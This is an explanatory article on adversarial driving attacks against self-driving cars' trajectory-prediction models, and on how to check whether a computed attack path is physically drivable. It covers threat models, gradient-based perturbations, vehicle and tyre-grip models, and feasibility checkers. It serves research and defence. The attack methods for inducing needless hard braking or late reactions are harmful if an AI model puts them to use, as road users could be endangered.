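# Dynamic feasibility in attacks on self-driving cars: could a real vehicle drive the adversarial trajectory?

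## Attacking a self-driving car by driving near it

A self-driving car predicts where nearby vehicles will go, mainly from how they have just moved. In the 2020s security researchers began to ask whether an attacker could drive a nearby vehicle in a pattern that makes the prediction badly wrong, so that the self-driving car brakes for nothing or fails to brake when it should. They compute such patterns by making small changes to the recorded path of an ordinary vehicle. A computed path is dynamically feasible if a real vehicle could drive it within its limits on acceleration, braking, steering and tyre grip. Many computed paths are not, and many papers call a path dynamically feasible after checking only kinematic feasibility, which is whether the motion is geometrically possible for a car, ignoring tyre forces.

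### From sensors to steering

A self-driving car's software runs in four stages. Perception uses cameras, radar and laser scanners to detect nearby objects and track their positions. Prediction forecasts where each object will go. Planning chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of the forecast positions, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The stages repeat several times a second, so a bad forecast persists only if new observations keep producing it.

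The prediction step is usually a neural network trained on recorded traffic. Its main input is the past trajectory of each nearby road user, given as a list of positions at fixed time intervals, and its output is a similar list of future positions. With nuScenes, a widely used set of urban driving recordings, researchers normally give the model four past positions, half a second apart, and have it predict the next twelve, which cover six seconds. Some models also take in headings, speeds or a map, and some return several possible futures with a probability for each. No model receives the other driver's intention, so a lane change has to be predicted from signs such as a drift towards the lane marking. That prediction is often right, and a model that ignored such drifts would be of little use, but an attacker can imitate the drift without changing lane.

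*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. The attacking vehicle drives straight ahead in the lane beside the ego vehicle, which is the self-driving car under attack. When the attacking vehicle follows its ordinary recorded path, the ego vehicle's forecast of that path is off sideways by 0.18 m on average. The researchers then shifted the attacking vehicle's positions over three seconds, none by more than half a metre, so that it weaves slightly while still going straight. The forecast now veers left by 1.27 m on average and crosses the ego vehicle's path, as if the attacking vehicle were changing lanes. Under the planning rules of Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, the ego vehicle tries to stop short of the crossing point, which requires a deceleration of 12 m/s², or about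 1.2 times gravity. That exceeds both the software's limit for normal driving and what most road cars can manage, so in practice the ego vehicle would brake as hard as its tyres allow.

A self-driving car that brakes suddenly can be hit from behind. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* that overcaution in early self-driving cars already created a risk of rear-end collisions. An emergency stop on a motorway makes that risk much greater. Zhang and colleagues also made Apollo 6.0 itself falsely forecast a lane change and brake, though only in a simulator.

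### The attacker

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that most papers on defending machine-learning models against deliberately misleading inputs studied toy games unconnected to any specific security concern. They asked researchers to state a threat model: the attacker's goals, knowledge and available actions.

An attacker who drives near the ego vehicle aims to make it decide unsafely, such as by braking needlessly or, probably worse, braking too late. In a second case from Zhang and colleagues, the attacking vehicle changes lane while the forecast shows it going straight, and the ego vehicle gets the signal 2.5 seconds later than it otherwise would.

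The attacker's knowledge of the prediction model varies from paper to paper. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including all its learned parameters, and can calculate how each input affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only feed the model inputs and see its outputs. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) and *SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) both assume white-box access and defend the assumption with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

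*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) assumes much less. Its method needs to know only whether each attempt pushed the prediction error past a chosen threshold. But working that out requires the predicted positions, which a car on the road does not publish. A driver in the next lane can see only whether the ego vehicle brakes. A more plausible attacker would obtain or train a similar model, compute the path against that, and hope the path also works against the car's own model. That hope is reasonable, since both Zhang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues found that paths computed against one model often raise the error of another.

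The attacker has to compute the path before driving it, so they also need to predict where the surrounding traffic will be. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the traffic's true future motion with forecasts, the attack kept 95% of its effect. The result depends mostly on the attacking vehicle's own motion.

The threat model restricts the attacker's actions more than anything else. The attacker can only steer, accelerate and brake the attacking vehicle. They cannot touch the ego vehicle's software or map, and deceiving its sensors is a different attack with different limits. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacking vehicle follows the computed path exactly, perhaps under software control. A human driver could hardly place a car to within a few tens of centimetres on a schedule of fractions of a second.

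### Computing an attack

The attacker starts from an ordinary trajectory and adds a perturbation, a small shift to each observed position or to the acceleration and steering that produce it. Most papers cap the shift at about a metre. A car 1.7 m wide in the centre of a 3.7 m lane can move a metre to either side before it leaves the lane.

Two measures express how wrong the forecast becomes. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance in metres between predicted and actual position, averaged over all the predicted steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step alone. With p for predicted positions, s for actual ones and T steps:

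ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖pₜ − sₜ‖  FDE = ‖p_T − s_T‖

A forecast that is off by 1, 2 and 6 m at three successive steps has an ADE of 3 m and an FDE of 6 m. Neither measure accounts for direction, so a metre towards the ego vehicle counts the same as a metre away from it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured the average deviation to the left, right, front and rear, and proposed half a lane width, about 1.85 m, as the threshold at which a deviation is likely to affect the ego vehicle. Their own braking example came from a deviation of 1.27 m, well below that threshold, so displacement errors are at best a rough guide to danger.

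To find a perturbation that makes the error large, white-box attacks mostly use projected gradient descent. The attacker begins with no perturbation or a random one and calculates the gradient, which shows how the error would change with a small change in each number of the input. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that raises the error. If the step has left the set of allowed perturbations, the attacker moves the result back to the nearest allowed one, and then repeats the whole procedure, typically 30 to 100 times. In symbols, with δ for the perturbation, α for the step size, C for the allowed set and L for the negative of the prediction error:

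δ′ = δ − α∇L(δ), then δ ← the member of C closest to δ′

This procedure isn't specific to cars, so the attacker has to put any requirement on the path into C or L. If C contains every path within a metre of the original, the optimiser can return any of them, however jagged. Suppose the path has a position every 0.1 s, and the perturbation shifts these positions alternately 10 cm left and 10 cm right. The sideways acceleration is then 0.4 m divided by (0.1 s)², or 40 m/s², which is roughly four times what ordinary tyres can hold.

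### Why the path has to be drivable

Nobody can carry out an attack that requires a path no car can follow. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019), which deals with malware, distinguishes altering the numbers a model receives from altering the real object they describe. Just as a list of altered program features may not correspond to any program that runs, a list of altered positions may not correspond to any path a car can drive. An attacker who tries to drive it anyway will end up on some other path, and the error computed for the listed positions does not carry over to that path.

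Impossible motion should also be easy to detect. The ego vehicle already tracks positions, and the differences between successive positions give acceleration and curvature (one divided by the turning radius). Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) examined two attacks that change positions directly and found average accelerations above 30 m/s², three times gravity, and average curvatures that correspond to a turning radius under 5 cm. A simple filter could reject such paths, but it would have to smooth the data first, because noise in the position measurements looks like acceleration. Cao and colleagues point out that the highest acceleration in nuScenes, which records real vehicles, is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can reach. Without smoothing, the filter would reject some real traffic.

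Even apart from the question of real attackers, an undrivable path is a poor test of a prediction model. The network was trained on real traffic, which doesn't determine what it should output for a vehicle that jumps sideways at four times gravity, so a large error there may reflect only the strangeness of the input. In the 2025 study by Schumann and colleagues, the ADE of one model was 0.12 m with no attack, 4.05 m when the attack could change positions freely, and 1.03 m when it could change them only through acceleration and steering. They conclude that the accuracy losses in earlier papers were probably due more to physically impossible inputs than to failures of the models. The model still shows some weakness under the restricted attack, since 1.03 m is about nine times its error with no attack.

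The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacks and trains the model to handle them. If the attacks are impossible, the effort may go into protection that nobody needs, but the evidence for this is mixed. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested it in three fields outside driving. Training on impossible traffic records fully protected software that detects networks of hijacked computers, raising its accuracy against realistic attacks on one dataset from 0% to 100%. For a classifier of film reviews, training on sentences with garbled letters raised accuracy against realistic word substitutions from 12% to 20%, while training on realistic substitutions raised it to 28%. Using four times as many garbled sentences did not close the gap.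 For malware, unrealistic examples gave almost no protection. The results seemed to depend on whether the unrealistic perturbations changed the input in the same direction as the realistic ones, and by as much.

Driving seems to fall somewhere in the middle. Cao and colleagues trained one prediction model against their own drivable attack and another against the earlier attack of Zhang and colleagues, which takes its limits from dataset statistics. Under the drivable attack, the undefended model had an ADE of 3.39 m. Training on the drivable attack reduced this to 2.54 m, and training on the earlier attack reduced it to 2.81 m, about two thirds of the benefit. In ordinary traffic, the share of forecasts that missed the true path rose from 28% to 35% after training on the drivable attack and to 38% after training on the earlier one. But only about a tenth of the earlier attack's paths broke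 the curvature limit, so the experiment doesn't cleanly compare impossible inputs with possible ones. At most, these results suggest that training on impossible paths may waste part of the defence.

### Four demands behind "realistic"

Papers on these attacks call for "realistic" or "natural" trajectories, terms that combine several requirements: the path should be drivable, close to normal driving, consistent with what the attacking vehicle does next, and hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues use "naturalness" to mean obeying physics and not driving recklessly. Yin and colleagues use "naturality" to cover physical limits, smoothness and an unchanged intention, so that the ego vehicle does not flag the path as an anomaly. Pierazzi and colleagues list similar requirements for attacks in general but keep them separate: the changes available to the attacker, the meaning that must survive them,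 plausibility to a human inspector, and resistance to filtering. Separating them is useful because a path can meet one requirement and fail another.

A path can stay close to the original and still be undrivable, as the 10 cm zigzag shows. Li and colleagues set no limits on acceleration or steering, and assume that a path close to the original will be feasible. This assumption is less risky when positions are half a second apart, as in nuScenes, because the same zigzag then needs only 1.6 m/s² of acceleration. It is less likely to hold for larger shifts.

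A drivable path can also be far from the original, since any car can swerve into the next lane. The main reason to forbid such large changes is that they make the experiment hard to interpret. Cao and colleagues observe that after a large change to the observed motion, nobody can tell whether the forecast changed because the model is fragile or because the motion now means something else. For example, if the attacking vehicle lurches towards the ego vehicle, braking is good driving and doesn't show that the ego vehicle's model is fragile.

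Researchers most often overlook the requirement that the attacking car's trajectory be consistent with its later manoeuvre. If the car in the earlier example, which weaves while going straight, ends up angled so sharply towards the next lane that it can no longer avoid crossing the line, the forecast of a lane change was correct and the attack failed. An evaluation that compares the forecast with the original recorded future would still count a large error. Schumann and colleagues made this point in 2025, with a car about to turn left across the ego vehicle's path. When they also required the attacking vehicle's future path to stay near the recorded one, the ADE fell from 1.03 m to 0.25 m.

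Gilmer and colleagues distinguish between perturbations that nobody can tell from the original and inputs that merely arouse no suspicion. An attacker on the road only has to meet the second, weaker standard, because the ego vehicle never has the unperturbed path for comparison. A path that respects limits on acceleration can still look suspicious, though. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple check on how much the acceleration varies caught 88% of their adversarial trajectories, but it also flagged 27% of normal ones, far too many for a car to treat every alarm as an attack.

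### The worst-case objection

Defenders of undrivable attacks have a good reply to much of this criticism. The paths that a car can drive within a metre of the original are a subset of all the paths within a metre, so the largest error over the full set is at least as large as the largest error over the subset. If a model holds up against every path within a metre, possible or impossible, it therefore holds up against every attack within that distance that a driver could carry out. This test has some appeal because it doesn't need a mathematical description of what a car can do, and any such description is approximate.

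The reasoning is sound, but it only helps when the worst-case error is small, which shows that the model is robust. These attacks keep finding large errors, which leave open whether any drivable path could cause an error nearly as large. The fourfold gap between 4.05 m and 1.03 m in the 2025 study gives an idea of how loose the bound can be.

An ordinary attack also does not compute the worst case. Projected gradient descent finds a high error but not necessarily the highest, so it gives only a lower bound on the worst case, while a safety claim needs an upper bound. In *AdvDO*, the earlier attack reached an ADE of 2.34 m against one model, with a tenth of its paths beyond the curvature limit, while the drivable attack from Cao and colleagues reached 3.39 m. The comparison is rough because the two attacks enforce closeness to the original path in different ways, but treating 2.34 m as an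 upper bound would have underestimated the possible error by about a metre.

Randomised smoothing comes closer to setting a real limit on how far an attack can shift the forecast. The defender makes many copies of the observed trajectory, adds random noise to each, runs the prediction model on them and averages the forecasts. For a given input, earlier theoretical work gives a region that the averaged forecast will, with high probability, not leave under any sufficiently small perturbation, whether or not a car could drive it. In the smoothing study by Schumann and colleagues, on recordings from German roundabouts, position noise of 25 cm cut one model's ADE under a small drivable attack from 4.99 m to 1.41 m, but raised it in ordinary traffic from 0.12 m to 0.34 m. Noise on acceleration and steering is less likely to produce impossible turns. When the model had also been trained with this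 noise, its ADE was 0.49 m under attack and 0.38 m in ordinary traffic. Without that training, its ADE under attack was 2.82 m, worse than with position noise.

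## How to compute whether a car could drive a trajectory

A trajectory gives positions and times but no braking, throttle or steering. To judge whether a car could drive it, a researcher calculates the acceleration and steering needed to move a car from each position to the next, and compares these with what real cars can do. The calculation takes a few lines of code, but the result depends on the vehicle model, the acceleration and steering limits, and the time between positions. A trajectory that passes one published check can fail another by a wide margin.

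### The kinematic bicycle model

Cao and colleagues and Schumann and colleagues both use the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into a single wheel at the middle of the front axle, does the same at the rear, and assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points, without slipping. Four numbers describe the car at any moment: its position x and y, its speed v, and its heading θ, which is the direction the car points. Two control inputs change them, the acceleration a and the curvature κ. In the version from Schumann and colleagues, a time step of length Δt takes the car to

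v′ = v + a·Δt  
θ′ = θ + v·κ·Δt  
x′ = x + v′·cos θ′·Δt  
y′ = y + v′·sin θ′·Δt

Curvature is the angle turned per metre travelled, so in the second line the car covers v·Δt metres and turns by κ times that distance. The last two lines move it along its new heading. For example, with a time step of half a second, a car travelling at a steady 10 m/s along a path with a curvature of 0.02 per metre turns by 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, and ends up 4.98 m forward and 0.50 m to the left.

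A driver controls the curvature of the car's path by setting the angle of the front wheels. If δ is that angle and L is the wheelbase (the distance between the axles), the middle of the rear axle follows a path of curvature tan δ / L. In a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m, turning the front wheels by 10 degrees gives a curvature of 0.065 per metre, or a turning radius of about 15 m. Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, write the model for the car's centre of gravity, which adds an angle to the equations. They also use the steering rate as an input instead of the curvature, so the front wheels take time to turn. With curvature as the input, the steering can jump from left to right from one step to the next unless the researcher adds a constraint to prevent it.

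To check a given trajectory, the researcher runs the model backwards:

v = distance to the next position / Δt  
θ = direction of the next position from this one  
a = (v′ − v) / Δt  
κ = (θ′ − θ) / (v·Δt)

Suppose the positions are (0, 0), (5, 0) and (9.98, 0.50), in metres, half a second apart. The first displacement is 5 m straight ahead, which gives a speed of 10 m/s and a heading of zero. The second is also 5 m long but points 0.1 radians to the left. The acceleration is therefore zero, and the curvature is 0.1 / (10 × 0.5), or 0.02 per metre. These values match the inputs of the earlier example.

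Each acceleration is computed from three positions, so the four observed positions that prediction models usually get from nuScenes yield only two accelerations. There is no earlier position from which to compute the speed and heading at the start, so Schumann and colleagues assume that both stay constant over the first two steps, and acknowledge that this may be false. Cao and colleagues print the formula for heading as the arctangent of x over y, where x and y are the car's position. Taken literally, this gives the direction from the map's origin to the car. Schumann and colleagues use the displacement instead, and anyone repeating the calculation should do the same.

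The plain formula fails when a car stops and backs up. The car's displacement reverses direction, so the formula returns a half-turn on the spot, with an unrealistically high curvature. Schumann and colleagues therefore treat a change of direction of more than 90 degrees in one step as a switch between forward and reverse gear, and flip the sign of the speed.

Computed curvature is unreliable when a car is nearly stationary, because the formula divides by speed. If a stationary car's measured position drifts by 2 cm and the direction of drift changes by one radian, the computed curvature is 50 per metre. This may explain part of the extreme curvature, over 20 per metre on average, that Schumann and colleagues found in attacks on positions, since their recordings show cars turning left at a junction, where drivers slow down or wait. Dividing by speed does not affect the extreme accelerations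 in the same study.

At each step, the backward calculation chooses two inputs, acceleration and curvature, to match two coordinates, so it can fit any list of positions, however jagged, as long as the car keeps moving. Satisfying the bicycle model therefore means little unless we also know which limits the inputs obeyed. If the dataset also records heading, the calculation has three numbers to match and can fail. For example, no inputs can reproduce a car that points north while moving east.

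### Limits for a passenger car

Researchers take their limits from different sources. Polack and colleagues set theirs for the planning software of a simulated car. Schumann and colleagues use the lowest and highest accelerations they recorded from sixteen people in a driving simulator. In *Waymax*, Gulino, Fu and colleagues (2023) fit accelerations and curvatures to the logged drives of Waymo's self-driving cars, take roughly the largest values and round up. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) present CARS, a system that generates crash scenarios, and take its limits from United Nations documents on automated lane keeping and on steering equipment.

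| Source | Forward acceleration | Braking | Curvature | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polack and colleagues | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | depends on speed | steering rate 0.5 rad/s |
| Schumann and colleagues | highest in the data | hardest in the data | 0.2 per metre | changes of at most 2 m/s² and 0.05 per metre |
| Gulino and colleagues | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 0.3 per metre | none |
| Xiao and colleagues | 7 m/s² | 7 m/s² | none | sideways acceleration 3.0 m/s², jerk 12.65 m/s³ |

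The two fixed curvature limits, 0.2 and 0.3 per metre, correspond to turning radii of 5 m and 3.3 m. To make those turns, a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase must turn its front wheels about 28 and 39 degrees. A family car that needs 10.5 m to turn round between kerbs can reach a curvature of about 0.27 per metre, since its outer front wheel traces a circle of 5.25 m radius and the middle of its rear axle one of about 3.8 m. So 0.2 is slightly strict and 0.3 slightly generous. Autoware Foundation's *Kinematic Feasibility Enforcer*, a component of open-source driving software, calculates the limit from each car's wheelbase and largest steering angle, and also caps how fast the heading may change.

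Differences between braking limits matter more. A car with good tyres on dry asphalt can brake at 8 to 10 m/s², so a limit of 6 m/s² excludes a real emergency stop. The figure of 7 m/s² from Xiao and colleagues matches the other vehicle's hardest braking in their regulatory driver model. In the same model, the car under test brakes at 4 m/s² for comfort and 6 m/s² at most. These values are conventions for deciding what a careful driver should cope with, and an attacker has no reason to keep to them.

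The same numbers are far too generous for forward acceleration. At a constant 6 m/s², a car reaches 100 km/h in 4.6 seconds, and most family cars take about twice as long. Cars also can't accelerate as hard at high speed, so a single limit cannot be right for both a junction and a motorway. Trajectory Supervisor, a tool that rates the safety of a self-driving car's planned path, includes *SupMod Kinematic Dynamic*, which has one test for the turning radius and another for motor limits that vary with speed.

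Only Polack and colleagues limit how fast the steering angle can change (they print the unit as rad/s², but describe the quantity as a rate). This limit has a large effect on weaving paths. Suppose an attack alters a straight path so that it curves at 0.05 per metre first one way and then the other, which the limits of Schumann and colleagues allow. With a wheelbase of 2.7 m, the front wheels must turn about 15 degrees between the two curves. At 0.5 rad/s this takes just over half a second. With positions every 0.1 s and no limit on steering rate, the optimiser may make the same change in a single step, more than five times as fast.

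### Tyre grip and the friction circle

The bicycle model lets a car take any curve at any speed. In reality a car on a curve accelerates sideways, towards the centre of the curve, and its tyres have to supply the force. The size of this lateral acceleration is

lateral acceleration = v²·κ

A car following a curve of radius 20 m (curvature 0.05 per metre) at 5 m/s (18 km/h) has a lateral acceleration of 1.25 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the lateral acceleration is 11.25 m/s². Ordinary tyres can sustain at most μg, where g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road. On dry asphalt, μ is about 0.9 to 1, so the limit is about 9 to 10 m/s² and the faster car would slide off the curve. A limit on curvature alone would accept both trajectories or reject both, because their curvature is the same.

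On their own, the fixed curvature limits establish only kinematic feasibility, because they can permit impossible lateral accelerations. At 15 m/s, a curvature of 0.2 per metre means 45 m/s² of lateral acceleration, and 0.3 per metre means 67.5 m/s², nearly seven times gravity. Even the limit of 0.05 per metre on changes to the curvature permits 11.25 m/s² on a straight road at that speed, which is also impossible. Schumann and colleagues' attacks on the inputs had an average curvature of only about 0.006 per metre, and cars at a junction drive slowly, so most of their paths probably needed little grip. The average doesn't rule out higher peaks, though.

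Braking and accelerating draw on the same grip as cornering. If a is the acceleration along the path, the two together must satisfy

√(a² + (v²κ)²) ≤ μg

Engineers call this the friction circle, because the possible combinations of braking and cornering acceleration fill a circle of radius μg. A car taking a bend of 50 m radius at 15 m/s needs 4.5 m/s² for cornering. On a dry road with μ = 1, it can still brake at 8.7 m/s². On a wet road with μ = 0.5, the tyres can provide only 4.9 m/s² in total, which leaves about 2 m/s² for braking. A path can therefore satisfy separate limits on braking and cornering but still require more grip than the tyres have when the car must do both at once. Because a path that is drivable on a dry road may not be drivable on a wet one, a claim of dynamic feasibility is incomplete without a friction coefficient.

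Trajectory Supervisor's *SupMod Friction* calculates the required acceleration from speed and curvature, corrects for air drag, and compares the total with the available grip. This test is easy to add to any attack that already computes acceleration and curvature at each step, because the only other number it needs is the friction coefficient μ.

In *The kinematic bicycle model*, Polack, Altché and colleagues (2017) tested when the simpler kinematic model can be trusted by comparing it with a simulated car that has nine degrees of freedom: three for its motion along the road, two for body roll and pitch, and one for the spin of each wheel. Both models followed curves of constant radius at different speeds. In the kinematic model, the necessary steering angle depends only on the radius. In the fuller model, the tyres slip, so the angle also depends on speed, and above a certain speed the two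 models no longer agree. Polack and colleagues concluded that the kinematic model is valid while lateral acceleration stays below half the available grip, 0.5μg, which is 4.9 m/s² on a dry road with μ = 1.

In their 2018 paper, Polack and colleagues turned this result into a steering limit that tightens as the car goes faster. In terms of curvature, it is close to

κ ≤ 0.5μg / v²

On a dry road, this allows curvatures of up to 0.2 per metre at 5 m/s, 0.022 at 15 m/s and 0.005 at 30 m/s, or radii of about 5, 46 and 183 m. The first value happens to match the fixed limit of Schumann and colleagues. Below about 18 km/h, a car's steering therefore sets its tightest turn. Above that speed, a planner has to account for the tyres to stay within the model's valid range. Polack and colleagues wanted to prevent a self-driving car's planner from giving its controller a path that the car cannot follow.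 An attacker who wants to drive a computed path also needs one that the car can follow.

On a dry road, a car may well hold a curve that takes between half and full grip (4.9 to 9.8 m/s²), but the kinematic model no longer gives the right steering angle, and a driver or controller has to correct for the slip. A researcher who rejects every path above half grip will discard some attacks that a skilled driver could perform. The comparison also used constant curves, on which the car has time to settle, whereas many adversarial paths weave. A weaving car rolls from side to side and its tyres respond with a delay, so half grip may be too high a limit for the quickest weaves, though the 2018 account of the test doesn't resolve this.

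For a car creeping through a junction, a simple kinematic model may be a better choice than a more detailed dynamic one. The dynamic model's tyre equations break down at low speed, where they divide by a number close to zero. This was part of the reason Kong and colleagues (2015), in *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, built their controller on a kinematic model after comparing both models' forecasts with experimental data. The controller worked at various speeds on winding roads.

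### The time between positions

Even with the right model and limits, the result depends on how often the trajectory lists a position, as the 10 cm zigzag showed. The acceleration is the first of three successive positions minus twice the second plus the third, divided by Δt². If the shifts alternate between 0.3 m to the left and 0.3 m to the right, the added acceleration can therefore be as large as

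4 × 0.3 / Δt²

This is 4.8 m/s² at two positions a second and 120 m/s² at ten.

This affects how to interpret the average accelerations in the study by Schumann and colleagues. The positions in its data were 0.1 s apart, and the attack that maximised average error by moving positions freely needed 53 m/s² on average. The same shifts at half-second spacing would have given about 2 m/s², which any car can manage. The finding is still right, because a path listed every 0.1 s has to be drivable at that spacing, but it doesn't carry over to attacks on nuScenes, where positions are half a second apart.

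However, widely spaced points can make a path look easier to drive than it is. The figure of 4.8 m/s² is the constant acceleration that would connect three successive positions. A car that keeps alternating sides has to reverse its acceleration halfway through every step, so it needs at least 8 × 0.3 / Δt², or 9.6 m/s², which is twice that figure and about the most that dry tyres can give. The error can be larger still. If a car swings 0.3 m to either side twice every second, it is back on the same side at each half-second reading, so its recorded path is straight even though the motion takes about 47 m/s². To judge whether a sparse path is drivable, a researcher has to decide what the car does between the points, as Cao and colleagues do when they reconstruct a denser trajectory before attacking it.

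Fine spacing, by contrast, magnifies measurement errors. An error of 1 cm in a single position changes the computed acceleration by up to 0.08 m/s² at two positions a second, and by up to 2 m/s² at ten. Jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, is more sensitive still because computing it takes a third round of differences. At ten positions a second, the same error changes jerk by up to 30 m/s³. Xiao and colleagues estimate that positions accurate to about a centimetre produce a noise floor of around 20 m/s³ in the computed jerk at this rate, even when the car moves smoothly. Their limit on jerk is 12.65 m/s³, so applying it to raw positions would reject a car because of measurement noise.

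They therefore first smooth the positions of every trajectory with a Savitzky-Golay filter. For each position, the filter fits a cubic curve to the seven positions centred on it, then replaces the position with the corresponding point on the curve. This barely changes slow movements. A weave that takes three seconds to go from one side to the other and back loses about a thousandth of its width, while a zigzag that changes sides at every position shrinks to 24% of its width.

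The smoothing filter treats a zigzag the same way whether it comes from a noisy sensor or an attacker's optimiser. For example, an alternation of 3 cm at ten positions a second needs up to 12 m/s² before smoothing, which is more than tyres can hold. After smoothing, it needs 2.9 m/s², just inside the lateral limit of 3.0 m/s² that Xiao and colleagues use. The smoothed figure is the better estimate of what the car did if the zigzag was sensor noise. If an optimiser produced it, the unsmoothed figure is right, because the zigzag is part of the computed attack and smoothing replaces that attack with a different path. The new path might also be a good attack, but checking this requires running it through the prediction model again.

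Schumann and colleagues avoid most of this problem by smoothing the recorded trajectories, which contain noise, before the attack and then measuring the perturbed trajectories without smoothing them. That order seems preferable for attacks. Xiao and colleagues were comparing crash scenarios from several generators, so they had some reason to treat them all the same way. For recordings from a German roundabout, they also subtracted the lateral acceleration of normal cornering before applying their limit, so that normal cornering wouldn't count against a car. But the tyres have to supply that acceleration too, so the adjusted number no longer measures how much grip the car uses.

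### Two general-purpose checkers

Researchers can run these tests with the open-source checker for planned paths in CommonRoad, a collection of driving scenarios and tools from the Technical University of Munich. *CommonRoad Drivability Checker* (Pek, Rusinov and colleagues) defines a trajectory as feasible if some sequence of permitted inputs makes a chosen vehicle model follow it while staying within the model's limits. At each step, the checker starts a simulated car in the state listed in the trajectory and uses a numerical optimiser to search for the constant inputs that bring the car as close as possible to the next listed state. The step passes if the remaining error is small enough. If any step fails, the checker rejects the trajectory and returns the part before the failure.

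The 2020 paper accepts an error of up to 0.02. In CommonRoad's online documentation, *Module feasibility*, the defaults are 0.02 for each of the two position coordinates and 0.03 for the heading, presumably in metres and radians. The documentation also lists bounds on acceleration and steering rate, and a friction-circle test. During the search, the optimiser multiplies the error by 100 for any input that violates any of these constraints.

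Every step restarts from the listed state, so small errors do not build up during the check as they would for a real driver. According to the documentation, simulating the whole trajectory from the recovered inputs can end on a somewhat different path. The margin is also less strict than it looks at short time steps. An extra 4 m/s² of acceleration moves a car by 2 cm in 0.1 s, so a step of that length can exceed the acceleration limits by about 4 m/s² and still pass. For a 0.2 s step, the allowed excess falls to about 1 m/s².

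The user chooses among four vehicle models and three vehicles, a Ford Escort, a BMW 320i and a VW Vanagon. The simplest model is a point that can accelerate in any direction, so a trajectory that passes with it may still require steering that a car can't do. The next, called "kinematic single-track", is the kinematic bicycle model. The remaining two include tyre forces, and the most detailed also represents the car's body and suspension. These two are the best suited to supporting a claim of dynamic feasibility, but they need more information than an attack on positions provides. If the initial steering angle is missing, for example, the software assumes it is zero, which could cause a path that starts in the middle of a turn to fail the check.

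The checker is fast enough to screen every adversarial trajectory in a typical study within minutes. When Pek and colleagues tested it on 1,000 random trajectories generated with the kinematic model, it took 1.95 ms for each. They also ran it on paths that other researchers had submitted to the CommonRoad benchmark. One of these, at an intersection, looked unremarkable on the map, but its fourth step required more acceleration than the vehicle could produce.

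Waymo's simulator Waymax uses a much simpler test. For each pair of successive states, it computes the acceleration from the change in speed, and the curvature from the change in direction divided by the distance covered. In the 2023 paper by Gulino and colleagues, a step is infeasible if the acceleration exceeds 6 m/s² in either direction or the curvature exceeds 0.3 per metre. The test uses no optimiser or error margin, and neither limit depends on the other or on speed. Waymo's bicycle model takes ten steps a second by default, and Waymo describes the vehicle in it as a frictionless, rigid body, so tyre grip is not modelled.

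Since the limits come from what Waymo's cars did in the logs, the test mainly shows whether a movement falls within the range of their driving. Gulino and colleagues designed it to catch glitches in simulated traffic, and it is a reasonable way to do that. As a test of what an attacker could drive, it can wrongly reject or accept a movement. It rejects a straight emergency stop at 8 m/s², which many cars can do. It accepts a curve of 20 m radius at a steady 15 m/s, because the acceleration it checks is zero and the curvature is 0.05 per metre, but the curve requires 11.25 m/s² of lateral acceleration. CommonRoad's friction circle does account for lateral acceleration, and whether it rejects the curve depends on the maximum acceleration stored for the chosen car.

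## Limits taken from dataset statistics: the 2022 attack by Zhang and colleagues

The Waymax check takes its limits from the logged driving of Waymo's cars. A year earlier, in 2022, Zhang and colleagues had used a similar idea in an attack. Their paper was the first to attack trajectory prediction for self-driving cars while requiring that a real vehicle could reproduce the path, and later papers on these attacks use it as a baseline. To meet this requirement, they kept speed, acceleration and jerk within the range of recorded traffic. The attack more than doubled the average prediction error, but its limits reflect recorded traffic more than what a car can physically do, and no real car drove any of the paths.

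### Five limits and a scaling factor

The attack shifts the attacking vehicle's observed positions directly, and recalculates any other input, such as speed, from the shifted positions. No position may move more than 1 m. Five quantities must also stay within three standard deviations of their mean in the dataset: speed, acceleration along the direction of travel, sideways acceleration, and the jerk in each of these two directions. For a quantity q with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the condition is

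μ − 3σ ≤ q ≤ μ + 3σ

The check also covers three unperturbed positions on either side of the altered stretch, so the path can't jump where the perturbation starts or stops. Zhang and colleagues put the share of the data inside this range at 99.9%, assuming a normal distribution (the textbook figure is 99.7%), and they looked over the resulting limits by hand to confirm that they were physically reasonable. Their supplement lists the upper limits for the three datasets:

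| Dataset | Time between positions | Speed | Acceleration along the path | Sideways acceleration | Jerk along the path | Sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape | 0.5 s | 21.1 m/s | 9.9 m/s² | 1.9 m/s² | 16.8 m/s³ | 3.2 m/s³ |
| NGSIM | 0.2 s | 20.8 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² | 2.0 m/s³ | 0.9 m/s³ |
| nuScenes | 0.5 s | 17.2 m/s | 2.6 m/s² | 0.9 m/s² | 3.9 m/s³ | 1.1 m/s³ |

When a perturbation Δ breaks any limit, the attack multiplies all of it by a single factor θ, the largest that brings the path back inside every limit. With H for the recorded history:

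maximise θ, subject to H + θΔ satisfying all limits and 0 ≤ θ ≤ 1

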